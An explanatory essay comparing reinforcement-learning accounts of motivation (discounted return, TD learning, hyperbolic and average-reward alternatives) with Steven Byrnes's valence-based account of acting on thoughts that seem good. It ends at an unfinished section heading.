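# Do people and animals maximise discounted future reward, or act on ideas that seem good?

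## The two pictures and what would count as evidence

Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that studies how an agent (a program, a robot, an animal) can learn what to do from the good and bad results of its own actions. Researchers usually give the agent the single aim of gathering as much reward as possible over the whole future, with later rewards counting for less than sooner ones. Since the 1990s, many neuroscientists and psychologists have successfully used the same mathematics to describe animals and people. Whether people actually have this aim is a separate question. Someone who gets up to make coffee may be maximising a sum of future rewards, or she may have stood up because the idea of coffee came to her and seemed good. The second description illustrates idea-based motivation, the view that people act when the thought of a plan seems good to them, without calculating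 a total of future reward.

### Reward, return and value

Reward, in reinforcement learning, is a number that the agent receives at each step. In a brain the corresponding thing is an internal signal that something good or bad is happening. An agent that looked only at the next number would never grind coffee beans, so theorists define its aim over the whole run of numbers to come. Write R₁ for the reward on the next step, R₂ for the reward on the step after that, and so on. The discounted return, G, is then

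G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the fraction of a reward's value that remains after one step of delay. Each further step multiplies the value by γ again, so equal delays shrink it by the same fraction, which is called exponential discounting. Part of its appeal is convenience, since the sum of discounted rewards stays finite when γ is below 1, even if the rewards never stop.

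Suppose grinding the beans and brewing the coffee are small nuisances, each with a reward of −1, and drinking the coffee has a reward of 10. With γ = 0.9, getting up has a return of −1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2, which is more than the 0 for staying put. With γ = 0.3, the return is −1 − 0.3 + 0.9 = −0.4, so the agent would stay put.

The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), which researchers call the effective horizon. It is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99, and it shows roughly how far ahead the agent looks. Rewards beyond the horizon still count. At γ = 0.9, the first ten steps carry about 65 per cent of the total weight, and a reward fifty steps away still counts for about half a per cent of its face value. How long the horizon lasts depends on the length of a step. For γ = 0.9, it is ten seconds if each step lasts a second and ten days if each step lasts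 a day, so anyone testing the formula on people has to specify the step length.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. A value function gives the return the agent can expect from each situation onward if it follows its policy. In *The Evaluative Mind*, the philosopher Julia Haas (2023) uses coffee to distinguish value from reward. Drinking the coffee is rewarding, while grinding the beans has value only because it leads to the drinking. In the numbers above, the value is 6.2 before grinding, 8 before brewing and 10 just before the first sip. Each value equals the reward on the next step plus 0.9 times the value of the situation that follows, as in −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2. This relation is called the Bellman equation.

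The relation also gives the agent a way to learn. In temporal-difference (TD) learning, the agent compares its estimate for one situation with the reward it has just received plus the discounted estimate for the next situation. The difference is the reward prediction error, which the agent reduces by adjusting its old estimate. Haas gives the example of a weather forecaster who on Monday puts the chance of rain on Saturday at 90 per cent, and on Tuesday lowers it to 60 per cent. The forecaster can learn from this before Saturday, because Tuesday's figure is already a reason to predict a lower chance of rain the next time a Monday looks like this one.

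An agent that acts on stored values uses model-free control, while one that works out consequences from a model of the world uses model-based control. If the coffee drinker, who wants the caffeine, hears that the tin now holds decaf, her stored value for grinding stays at 6.2 until a few disappointing cups lower it, but a value worked out from a model falls at once. Both kinds of control ordinarily serve to maximise the discounted return, and they differ only in how the agent arrives at its values. Evidence that people plan ahead therefore doesn't count against the maximising picture.

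### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard introductory textbook on reinforcement learning, claim that whatever we mean by goals and purposes "can be well thought of" as maximising the expected cumulative sum of one received number, the reward. They call this the reward hypothesis. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) points out that the same literature also uses "goal" to mean a concrete accomplishment, such as grasping a spoon or getting to the refrigerator. Much of the argument about human motivation depends on whether pursuing these concrete goals can be reduced to maximising reward.

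Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what has to be true of goals for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a preference ordering over histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. They then prove that a reward that depends only on the agent's latest experience can express the ordering exactly when the ordering satisfies five axioms. Four come from the expected-utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

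- the agent can compare any two prospects, if only to be indifferent between them;
- its preferences do not run in circles;
- mixing the same third prospect into both options leaves their ranking alone;
- for any prospect ranked between a better and a worse one, some gamble on those two is exactly as good.

The fifth axiom specifies how much a preference between two histories shrinks when one extra step comes before them, which determines γ. The agent maximises the discounted return if γ is constant and below 1, and a plain total or a long-run average if γ stays at 1. So a person could satisfy the reward hypothesis without discounting at all.

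People may break the axioms. Someone who can neither rank justice and mercy nor call them equal breaks the first axiom. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises the hypothesis on this ground, because a single number cannot represent goods that a person is unable to compare.

For anyone who wants evidence, the bigger problem is that the hypothesis is so easy to make true. Bowling and colleagues note that the four standard axioms are enough to make it true if the reward may depend on the whole history. We can then define the reward for each event as the amount by which it raises the agent's utility. This works for any agent with consistent preferences, whatever motivates it, so we learn nothing from it about motivation. To test the hypothesis, researchers have to specify the reward beforehand, as food, money or a measurable signal in the brain, and then check whether behaviour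 maximises its sum.

### Acting on a thought

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes describes the rival picture in *[Valence series] 1. Introduction*. He starts with someone who thinks "I could open the window right now" and then either opens it or decides to leave it shut. Byrnes proposes that the difference depends on a brain signal he calls valence. A thought with positive valence stays in mind, and if it includes an immediate plan to move, the movement is likely to follow. If the valence is negative, the brain drops the thought and turns up another, partly at random. This picture allows for foresight. A person who feels cold will climb the stairs for a sweater, even though they don't enjoy climbing stairs, because they are thinking "I'm getting a sweater" and that thought includes the good consequence. But the picture has no step in which the person adds up future rewards.

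### A quarrel over the name

Byrnes nevertheless calls this system model-based reinforcement learning. He means that the brain has a model of the world, corrects it when predictions fail, uses it to make decisions, and learns from what hurt or went well. He does not mean that the brain runs any particular published algorithm. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, he also lists the distinction between model-based and model-free among the unhelpful concepts that people borrow from AI to interpret behaviour.

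Not everyone accepts the term "reinforcement learning" for what the brain does. Byrnes has published a note on an argument about this with the neuroscientist Eli Sennesh, and warns that Sennesh does not necessarily endorse the summary. The note gives two objections. One is that the term suggests reward is something out in the environment, when the brain must build its reward from internal signals. The other is that it suggests the brain is maximising an exponentially discounted sum of future rewards in particular. Byrnes answers that if brain-like algorithms appeared on a code-sharing site, everyone in AI would classify them as reinforcement learning. He adds that psychologists had the term first. Edward Thorndike's law of effect, from the early twentieth century, holds that actions with satisfying results become more likely in the same situation, and Byrnes counts anything with that property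 as reinforcement learning.

The complaint about reward has good support, but it is the easier one to answer. Haas cites what Juechems and Summerfield call the paradox of reward: an animal's environment doesn't supply points as a video game does, and the taste of an apple is only a sensation until the animal's brain interprets it as rewarding. Some theorists accept this and keep the framework. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ties reward to the body's internal state and cites evidence that changes in that state alter dopamine signals. Textbooks also accept that an animal computes its rewards inside its own body, but they treat the agent as only part of the animal and place that computation outside it.

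The complaint about the discounted sum is substantive, and Sennesh's published work shows what he would use instead. In *Deriving time-averaged active inference from control principles*, Sennesh, Theriault and colleagues (2022) model an organism that minimises a cost averaged over an indefinitely long time, with no exponential discount. They cite findings by ecologists and neuroscientists that animals in many decisions optimise a capture rate, which is rewards minus costs, divided by time. Their controller still solves a version of the Bellman equation. The term "reinforcement learning" is a poor guide to what each researcher believes, because Sennesh, at least in that paper, drops exponential discounting but keeps long-run optimisation, while Byrnes accepts the term but doubts the running total.

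### Three claims in one sentence

"People maximise discounted future reward" can mean at least three things. The behavioural claim is that people's overall behaviour yields about as much discounted reward as anything else they could have done. The circuit claim is that some learning mechanism in the brain computes a discounted value, much as TD learning does, and uses it to adjust later behaviour. The motivational claim is that people act on a plan because of the discounted reward they expect from it.

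Any of these claims could be true while the other two were false. The behavioural claim alone would be true of an insect whose fixed responses, shaped by natural selection, happen to earn the maximum reward in its habitat, though nothing in the insect computes a value or expects anything. The circuit claim alone would be true of a person whose brain computes discounted values and uses them to tune eye movements and tennis serves, but who chooses jobs and holidays on other grounds and, measured by return, chooses badly. The motivational claim alone would be true of a woman who imagines how each coming year would feel, marks down the later years, adds up the results and does whatever scores best. Her forecasts are poor, so her behaviour does not maximise reward, and she does the arithmetic on paper, so she needs no special circuit for it.

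The idea-based account directly conflicts only with the motivational claim. Byrnes gives the brain a "critic", a learning system that judges ideas as good or bad based on past rewards, so finding neurons that compute value would not by itself count against his view. Whether it did would depend largely on what goes into that value.

Each word in "exponentially discounted sum" could also be wrong. People may add up discounted rewards but discount them along some other curve, such as the hyperbola A/(1 + kD), where A is the amount, D the delay and k the steepness. Or rewards may not lose value with delay, and delay may matter only because it uses up time in which the animal could be earning, as on the capture-rate account. Or people may discount rewards without adding them up. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 5. The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning*, Byrnes distinguishes a summation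 rule, on which value is the expected sum of all future rewards, from a switch rule, on which value is the expected next reward, whenever it comes. If you promise a child one biscuit in one minute and another in two, the second biscuit raises the value of waiting on the summation rule, but on the switch rule it makes no difference until the child has had the first. Byrnes suspects that the switch rule is closer to what the brain does.

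The two rules agree when there is only one reward to come, as in a game of Go that ends in a win or a loss. The same is true in an experiment that offers a choice between one payment sooner and a larger one later, because each option leads to a single payment. Such an experiment can show how the value of a reward falls with delay, but not whether people add up rewards that arrive at different times.

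The idea-based picture is also hard to refute. Byrnes says it should feel almost tautological that people do things exactly when the thought of doing them has positive valence. On this view, if somebody acted, something about the idea must have appealed to them, so no single action can count against it. Experiments can, however, examine where the appeal comes from. If a plan's appeal always equalled the discounted sum of the rewards it would bring, the two pictures would be the same.

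The two pictures lead to different predictions when a person's thoughts change but the rewards do not. In Byrnes's example, going to the gym appeals to a person who thinks of it as keeping a New Year's resolution, and repels the same person when they think of the noise, the cold and the smell, though the trip and its consequences are the same. A defender of maximising can reply that each way of thinking prompts a different, imperfect estimate of the same total reward. This reply is fair while the person lacks information, but strained if the trip's appeal still changes with what they have in mind after they have learned every relevant fact. Another test is a reward that comes late in a plan, which the person knows about but isn't thinking of. It should add to the plan's appeal if people are moved by expected total reward, but if they are moved by the thought, it should add nothing until something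 brings it to mind.

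## Theory: why the discount is exponential, and what else it could be

Exponential discounting began as a simplification, the philosopher Callender writes in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting* (2021). Paul Samuelson, the economist who proposed it in 1937, called many of its assumptions arbitrary and doubted that anyone could learn much from studying a person who discounted that way. Frank Ramsey, who worked on the same kind of model in 1928, thought any discounting of later satisfactions was ethically indefensible, according to *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*. Economists, biologists and computer scientists have since found better reasons for the exponential form, but each depends on conditions that an animal or a person may not meet.

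### Sums over endless time

An agent that earns rewards forever cannot rank its options by total reward, because one reward a day and two rewards a day both add up to infinity. With exponential discounting at γ = 0.9 per day, the totals are 10 and 20, so the agent can rank them. Hyperbolic discounting doesn't solve this problem, because with k = 1 the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ..., and their sum grows without limit. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) therefore restricts hyperbolic discounting to tasks that end.

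But many other curves also have a finite total. The weights 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on add up to about 1.64, and they fall steeply at short delays and slowly at long ones, as a hyperbola does. Animals also die, and over a life of 30,000 days even the hyperbola's weights add up to only about 11. Endless time is a problem for theorists proving things about agents that run forever, but it gives an animal no reason to prefer one curve over another.

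### Learning one step at a time

The Bellman equation, V = r + γV′, provides a better reason. Here r is the next reward, and V and V′ are the values of the present and the next situation. The equation holds because every reward after the next one carries exactly one more factor of γ now than it will a step later, so multiplying V′ by γ gives the present value of all those later rewards. TD learning relies on this property, which means the agent doesn't have to remember when each reward is due.

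A single hyperbola has no such shortcut. Suppose k = 1 and the agent has stored 6 as the value of the next situation. The 6 may stand for an immediate reward of 6 or for a reward of 12 one step later, since 12/2 = 6. One step earlier, the reward of 6 is worth 6/2 = 3, while the reward of 12 is worth 12/3 = 4. An agent that has stored only the 6 cannot tell whether the earlier value should be 3 or 4.

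*Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2009) shows that if a learner applies a hyperbolic discount at each change of situation, its overall discounting depends on how it divides up the wait. In simulations, the learner discounted hyperbolically when it treated a ten-step wait as one long situation, but exponentially when the same wait was split into ten one-step situations. With k = 1, the undivided wait leaves 1/11 of the reward's value, while ten steps that each halve the value leave 1/1,024.

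An animal that stores one number per situation and updates it step by step has to discount exponentially, or else in a way that depends on how it divides time into steps. An animal that plans by imagining a whole course of events can weight rewards by any function of their delay, as long as it knows roughly when each reward will come.

### Plans that survive reconsideration

Economists have been more interested in whether people stick to their plans. Suppose someone can have 60 on day 10 or 100 on day 15, and discounts by the hyperbola A/(1 + kD) with k = 0.2 per day. On day 0 the smaller payment is worth 60/(1 + 2) = 20 and the larger is worth 100/(1 + 3) = 25, so she plans to wait for the larger one. On day 10 the smaller payment is available immediately and worth its full 60, while the larger is five days away and worth 100/(1 + 1) = 50, so she takes the 60. This preference reversal happens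 on day 7.5, when both payments are worth 40, even though she has learned nothing new and the payments have not changed.

| Discount curve | Day 0: the 60 | Day 0: the 100 | Day 10: the 60 | Day 10: the 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola, k = 0.2 | 20 | 25 | 60 | 50 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.95 | 35.9 | 46.3 | 60 | 77.4 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.85 | 11.8 | 8.7 | 60 | 44.4 |

No exponential curve can produce the reversal. On any day t up to day 10, the larger payment is worth 100γ^(15−t) and the smaller is worth 60γ^(10−t). The ratio of the first to the second is (5/3)γ⁵, which does not depend on t. Her preference is therefore the same on every day up to day 10: the 100 if γ is above about 0.903, and the 60 if it is below.

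Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved the general result. He imagined a person who spreads a fixed stock of goods over the coming years, weights each year's satisfaction by its distance from the present, and can revise the plan later. Someone who decides in 1956 how to divide goods between 1957 and 1958 will keep to that decision in 1957 only if the two years still have the same importance relative to each other. For this to hold at every date, the weight must shrink by the same fraction with each additional year of delay. That fraction can be zero, which means not discounting at all.

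Strotz supposed that most of us are born with a discount curve that overvalues the near future and learn consistency from our parents. He did not think exponential discounting described ordinary people, and he wrote that he had so far given no reason why anyone should discount that way. People who know their own weakness can bind themselves in advance. Strotz chose to receive his salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. Where binding isn't possible, a person can pick the best plan among those they will carry out.

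His theorem also assumes that a reward's weight depends only on its distance from the present. Callender, drawing on the economist Yoram Halevy, shows why this matters by defining three conditions. Preferences are stationary if delaying both payments equally doesn't change their ranking. They are consistent if the ranking of two dated payments doesn't change as the dates approach. They are invariant if the choice between payments at given distances doesn't depend on today's date. Any two of these conditions imply the third. Suppose a woman today prefers $100 now to $120 in a week, but prefers $120 in a year and a week to $100 in a year. Her preferences are not stationary, but she hasn't reversed any choice. After a year, she may still be willing to wait the extra week, in which case her preferences are consistent but not invariant. Most experiments question people on only one date, so they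 can't show whether someone like her would later reverse her choice.

Economists usually call preference reversals irrational because a trader could exploit them. The trader charges the person a small fee on day 0 to swap the 60 for the 100, and another on day 9 to swap back. Callender replies that the trader would need to know when the person's preference will flip and what she will pay, and that people rarely meet anyone who knows this much. An exponential discounter with a very low γ, meanwhile, can spend a fortune in a weekend without ever being inconsistent. I find the exploitation argument weak even as advice about how to choose, and more importantly, it doesn't describe how people actually choose.

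 It concerns how people ought to discount, and gives no evidence about how they do.

Thoughtful planners may also break the rule. Galperti and Strulovici (2013), in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, argue that anyone who looks ahead properly will care about their overall well-being in every future period, not only the satisfaction felt in that period, and is therefore bound to be inconsistent over time. Suppose you discount future well-being exponentially, giving tomorrow's a weight of 0.4, the next day's 0.16 and the day after that 0.064. Tomorrow's well-being includes the concern you will have then for the days that follow, so satisfaction on those days counts both directly and through the well-being of earlier days. The total weights on satisfaction are therefore 0.4, 0.32 and 0.256. They fall by 60 per cent over the first day but by only 20 per cent over each later day,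 which produces preference reversals.

### The chance of being there to collect

Biologists justify discounting by the risk that a delayed reward may never arrive, a reason that applies more directly to animals. *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, by the economists Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), describes a blackbird waiting for raspberries to ripen while a flock of crows may strip the bush first. If the crows have a 10 per cent chance of coming on any given day, the berries have a 0.9 chance of lasting one day, 0.81 of lasting two days, and so on. To get the most berries on average, the bird should then act like an exponential discounter with γ = 0.9. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, by Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), states the equivalence generally: discounting by γ gives every policy the same value as not discounting and facing a 1 − γ chance of dying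 at each step.

On this reading γ measures a danger in the world and has nothing to do with impatience. The match is exact only if the danger is constant and the animal knows how large it is. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, worked out what happens when the animal doesn't know. Call the hazard rate λ, so that a reward has a chance e^(−λt) of surviving until time t. Suppose the animal's beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k, which makes low hazards more likely than high ones. The chance of survival, averaged over everything λ might be, is

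∫₀^∞ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) ÷ (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

This is the hyperbola, and its steepness k is the average hazard that the animal expects. Other beliefs about λ give other curves.

A simpler case shows the reason more clearly. A squirrel has buried a nut in a place that is either perfectly safe or so exposed that thieves have an even chance of finding the nut each night, and it thinks the two are equally likely. The nut's chances of lasting one, two and three nights are 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625. The nut loses a quarter of its value over the first night but only a tenth of its remaining value over the third, because a nut that has lasted two nights is probably in the safe place.

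Dasgupta and Maskin show that Sozou's result doesn't explain preference reversals, though it is often taken to. As the days pass and the reward is still there, the animal has evidence that the hazard is low, so it should become more patient. Suppose someone choosing between the payments of 60 and 100 starts with an expected hazard of 0.2 per day. If both offers survive for ten days, she should lower that estimate to 1/15. On day 10 the larger payment, still five days away, is then worth 100/(1 + 5/15) = 75, which beats 60. The ratio is five to four, exactly as it was on day 0. Her discount curve is hyperbolic at every moment, but she keeps to her plan because the curve flattens as she learns. Her preference would reverse only if she went back to k = 0.2 each time she chose, ignoring the days the offers had already survived.

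Dasgupta and Maskin offer a different explanation, based on uncertainty about when the reward will come. Their blackbird can watch a raspberry bush or a richer blackberry bush that will probably ripen later, and either might ripen early. At first the chance of early blackberries helps to make the longer wait worthwhile. As time passes without any fruit, the chance of early ripening shrinks. This reduces the value of waiting for blackberries more than the value of waiting for raspberries, because the blackberries are worth more. Eventually the bird does better to switch to the raspberries, so it reverses its preference even though each choice was right when it was made. The result needs some assumptions about when fruit is likely to ripen, and it can fail if only the raspberries have a chance of ripening early during some period.

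### Many exponential learners at once

Hyperbolic choices would not rule out TD learning in the brain, because a group of exponential learners can produce them. Take three learners with discount factors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. They value a reward of 1 that is one step away at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, for an average of 0.5. They value the same reward three steps away at 0.001, 0.125 and 0.729, for an average of 0.285, and the patient learner now supplies 85 per cent of the total. At short delays the impatient learners pull the average down quickly. At long delays they have almost nothing left to lose, so the average falls at the patient learner's slower pace. With learners spread evenly over every discount factor from 0 to 1, the average is exactly hyperbolic:

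∫₀¹ γ^D dγ = 1/(1 + D)

Kurth-Nelson and Redish built a simulated animal on this principle. It contained many small learners, each with its own γ and its own set of values, and it chose between two levers by a vote among them. They tested it with a procedure psychologists use on real animals, which adjusts the delay on one lever until the animal presses both equally often. An exponential discounter will wait the same extra time for a larger reward however far off both rewards are, whereas a hyperbolic discounter will wait longer when both are further off. With k = 0.2, for instance, a hyperbolic discounter values 60 in 2.5 days the same as 100 in 7.5 days, a gap of 5 days, and 60 in 10 days the same as 100 in 20 days, a gap of 10. The simulated animal's gaps grew as a hyperbolic discounter's would, although every learner inside it was exponential.

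The learners have to keep their values separate for the overall discount curve to be hyperbolic. When Kurth-Nelson and Redish made them share one set of values, discounting over a chain of short situations became exponential again. The curve is shallower when the learners are more patient, and it isn't a hyperbola when very patient learners are mixed with very impatient ones. A brain might have a mix of discount factors if they vary from neuron to neuron.

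Fedus and colleagues applied the idea to larger learning systems. They trained one neural network to estimate values for several discount factors at once and combined the estimates in a weighted sum. In a small test world, the agent chose among numbered paths. A path's reward rose linearly with its number, and its length rose with the square of that number. The agent could die on the way, at a hidden hazard rate drawn afresh each time. The hyperbolic estimates of the paths' values had an average squared error of 0.002, against at least 0.566 for agents with a single γ. The test favoured the hyperbolic estimates, because the hazard rates came from the distribution for which hyperbolic discounting is correct. When Fedus and colleagues drew the rates from a uniform distribution instead, the gap shrank, with errors of 0.235 for the hyperbolic estimates and 0.266 for the best single γ.

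Hyperbolic discounting itself made no clear difference on Atari video games. The hyperbolic agent beat a strong standard agent on 14 of 19 games, but as far as Fedus and colleagues could tell, the gain came from learning over several horizons. An agent that learned the same range of values but chose actions using a single exponential discount did about as well.

These results weaken the connection between the circuit claim and the behavioural claim, because each learner in a brain could compute an exponentially discounted value while the whole animal discounts in some other way. How an animal discounts future reward in its choices is therefore poor evidence about what any one circuit computes.

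### Reward per step

A more radical alternative drops the discount and maximises average reward per step over the long run. In an example from Naik and colleagues, an agent repeatedly chooses between going left for an immediate reward of 1 and going right for a later reward of 2. Suppose either route takes five steps to return to the choice, and the reward of 2 comes on the fifth. Going right then earns an average of 0.4 per step, and going left earns 0.2. A discounting agent compares 1 with 2γ⁴, so it goes right only if γ is above about 0.84. With γ = 0.8, it always goes left and earns half of what it could.

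Raising γ solves the problem in principle. As γ approaches 1, the discounted return multiplied by 1 − γ approaches the average reward, and *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (2025) uses this fact to find nearly optimal policies. But an agent new to the place cannot know how high γ must be, because it does not know how long its actions take to bring reward. If the two routes took fifty steps instead of five, for example, γ would have to exceed 0.986. Very high values also make learning slow and possibly unstable, as *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) points out.

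Naik and colleagues, who include Richard Sutton, known for the reward hypothesis, go on to argue that discounting doesn't define a proper objective for agents in a large world. A proper objective gives each policy one score. The usual definition in discounted reinforcement learning instead compares policies situation by situation, and counts a policy as optimal if no other policy has a higher value in any situation. Such a policy always exists if the agent can follow any policy. But a large world has too many situations for an agent to store an action for each, so the agent has to approximate by treating similar situations alike. For example, a forager that can't tell two clearings apart must turn the same way in both, even if left is better in one and right is better in the other. Turning left and turning right each have the higher value in one clearing, so the definition gives no way to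 choose between them.

Giving a policy a single score requires deciding how much each situation counts. Naik and colleagues consider weighting each situation by the share of its life that the agent spends there, which makes γ irrelevant. Write r̄ for the average reward per step. At a randomly chosen moment the agent can expect a reward of r̄ on the next step, r̄ on the step after, and so on, so its average discounted return is r̄(1 + γ + γ² + …) = r̄/(1 − γ). Changing γ multiplies every policy's score by the same factor, so policies always rank in the same order as they would by r̄ alone.

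Another way to get a single score is to measure the discounted return from wherever the agent begins. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) defines the discounted objective this way, as an expectation over whole trajectories. Naik and colleagues reject the starting point as a standard because it favours the early part of a life that may never end, and because the agent may never return to where it began. This argument against discounting is persuasive for a program that controls the temperature of a data centre indefinitely, but less so for an animal, which is born once and dies, and whose early life may well deserve extra weight.

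Average-reward agents can still learn step by step. Their version of the Bellman equation is V = r − r̄ + V′, where V measures how much better than average the agent will do from here. The equation subtracts r̄, the reward the agent ordinarily earns per step, from the reward at each step. In the example with two routes, an agent that averages 0.4 per step would ordinarily earn 5 × 0.4 = 2 in the time either trip takes. Going right brings in 2, which equals that amount, while going left brings in 1, which is 1 less. Delay makes a reward less attractive because the agent could have earned other rewards in that time, and ecologists apply the same reasoning to foraging animals. The agent can learn r̄ by keeping a running average of its rewards, as the simulated sellers do in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), which adopts the average-reward objective because of Naik and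 colleagues' argument.

Discounting has a mathematical advantage. With γ = 0.9, an error of 10 in the estimate for the next situation adds an error of only 9 to the present one, so repeated updates shrink errors. Without a discount, the full error carries over, and adding the same amount to every value still satisfies the equation. *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026) explains that this lack of shrinkage has made average-reward TD learning harder to analyse, and addresses it by adding a constraint that the correct values must satisfy. Engineers have mostly kept the discount for such practical reasons. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) notes that most leading algorithms train on discounted sums but researchers judge them by total or average reward, and calls the discounted objective a "crutch".

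An organism could use the same shortcut. Exponential discounting suits an animal that faces a constant, familiar danger or learns from one stored number per situation, but the theory doesn't require natural selection to have produced it. Evidence against the exponential curve would also be compatible with much of the maximising account, because hyperbolas, mixtures of learners and long-run averages all still take account of every future reward. On the idea-based account, people do not act on a total of future rewards, whatever the discount curve.

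## Theory: acting on thoughts that seem good

Byrnes proposes a loop instead of a running total. A thought comes up, learned predictors score it, innate circuits convert the scores into valence, and the valence determines whether the brain keeps the thought or replaces it. He assigns each step to a part of the brain, but presents these assignments as his own beliefs, not as scientific consensus.

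### From thought to action

Thoughts come from what Byrnes calls the Thought Generator, roughly the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Over a lifetime, the cortex builds a model of the world by predicting the next sensory input and correcting the model when a prediction fails. A thought, in his sense, is whatever the model represents at a given moment, such as a sight, a memory, a plan or the next line of a song. The senses limit what a person can think. Someone looking at an empty desk can imagine a cat on it, but can't think that they are seeing one. The rest of the loop selects among the many thoughts that remain possible.

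Perhaps hundreds of predictors take each thought as input. Each of these predictors has learned from experience to predict one signal, such as salivation, goosebumps or the release of the stress hormone cortisol, and one of them predicts valence. Byrnes places most of them in the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain, and in neighbouring areas such as the amygdala. They respond to thoughts as well as sensations, so imagining a very salty cracker can make a person's mouth water.

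The scores go to the hypothalamus and brainstem, whose circuits Byrnes takes to be mostly innate. These circuits also receive direct information about things like pain, hunger and taste. Usually this information gives no evidence about whether a plan is good, so the valence equals the learned guess. When it does, the circuits replace the guess with their own value, which Byrnes calls an override. Stubbing a toe produces a negative override, and eating when hungry produces a positive one. Overrides are the closest thing in his model to the rewards of reinforcement learning. They also train the predictor, moving its next guess in a similar case towards the override's value.

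The sweater example shows both modes. A man downstairs feels cold and thinks of putting on his cosy sweater. His valence predictor, trained by his experience with earlier sweaters, gives the thought a positive score. During the thirty seconds he spends on the stairs, nothing good has happened yet, so his innate circuits have no basis for correcting the score. It stays positive, and he keeps climbing. Once the sweater is on, the warmth and soft wool trigger an override, which corrects the predicted score if it was too high or too low. If he had remembered halfway up that the sweater was in the wash, his thought would have changed, the score would have fallen, and he would have stopped.

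Valence is therefore not the same as pleasure. According to *[Valence series] 1. Introduction*, a thought can be appealing because it includes something good the person expects later, as on the stairs, or because the person is attending to something good now, such as a massage. People would call only the massage pleasant.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers defends a similar view, based on research into emotion. In *On Valence*, Carruthers (2023) describes people as imagining alternative actions and outcomes, responding to each with feeling, and generally choosing the option with the highest valence, provided it doesn't conflict with goals they already have. He holds that valence moves people only indirectly, by influencing a decision, which produces an intention, which moves the body. He cites evidence that valence and decisions depend on different brain networks. Valence involves the orbitofrontal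 cortex, behind the eyes, and deeper structures, while the anterior cingulate and dorsolateral prefrontal cortex resolve competition between options.

Byrnes thinks a single signal both rates the thought and releases the action. This is compatible with separate networks, because he regards valence as the last step of a calculation that involves systems all over the brain. It is harder to reconcile with the role Carruthers gives to existing goals. On Carruthers's account, a woman who has decided to finish a report may pass over a more appealing idea because she has already decided, whereas on Byrnes's, her decision can keep her working on it only by making the thought of continuing more appealing.

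### One action, several thoughts

Textbook reinforcement learning assigns value to situations and actions, whereas Byrnes assigns valence only to thoughts. In his gym example, the trip itself has no valence. Whether a woman goes depends on which thoughts about it come to mind, such as her resolution or the noise and smell, and on how strongly each thought attracts or repels her.

Byrnes argues that a person compares thoughts one after another, because two thoughts are different patterns of activity in the same neurons and can't be fully active together. For example, someone thinks of going to the gym, then of going to a café instead. If the café seems worse, the brain drops that thought and returns to the gym. Byrnes imagines the same process in a fish swimming left towards its cave, which briefly considers turning right towards a reef where it often feeds. If the reef seems less good, the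 fish carries on to the cave, perhaps with a slight twitch to the right.

Byrnes suspects that this mechanism descends from something like the way bacteria swim. A bacterium tends to swim straight while conditions improve and to turn in a random direction when they get worse. On average this takes it somewhere better, although it doesn't estimate what it will find there. A brain could likewise reach good plans by keeping good thoughts and replacing bad ones, without adding up future rewards.

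Thoughts that often follow one another also affect each other's valence. *[Valence series] 2. Valence & Normativity* (2023) suggests that if the resolution and the noise keep reminding the woman of each other, learning will bring their valences closer together. The resolution will lose some of its appeal and the noise will become slightly less repellent, even if she never visits the gym. This is textbook TD learning, except that it follows the order of her thoughts rather than the order of events in the world.

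An imagined future can also lead to a plan. The thought of a sandwich for dinner seems good, so the thought of walking to a particular deli and eating one there seems good too. This second thought includes something to do now, so the person gets up. Bad futures are harder for the theory to explain. If the brain drops thoughts with negative valence, people should stop thinking about possible disasters instead of preparing for them. Byrnes agrees that people often do stop thinking about them, and that they give too little thought to how their hopeful plans might fail. When people do prepare, he thinks they may be picturing the good alternative, such as victory instead of defeat. He attributes persistent worries to involuntary attention, a separate mechanism that can keep an unpleasant thought in mind.

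Carruthers explains why people find it hard to look away from a gruesome accident without adding a separate mechanism. He says that negative valence itself attracts attention, since bad things are as important to know about as good ones. The drawback of Byrnes's version is that it adds a mechanism that works against the main one, and he needs an independent way to tell when each is operating.

The theory is more distinctive when a present bodily state affects a plan for much later. Suppose a man who feels sick today has to order a cake for next week, when he knows he'll be well and will enjoy it. Byrnes expects the order to still feel slightly repellent, because a predictor predicts that the thought will lead to eating, and the innate circuits respond by lowering the thought's valence. The man may order the cake anyway, perhaps because he likes to think of himself as someone who plans sensibly.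 If he were simply adding up expected rewards, today's nausea would affect the order only if it distorted his forecast of how much he would enjoy the cake.

### The next reward or all of them

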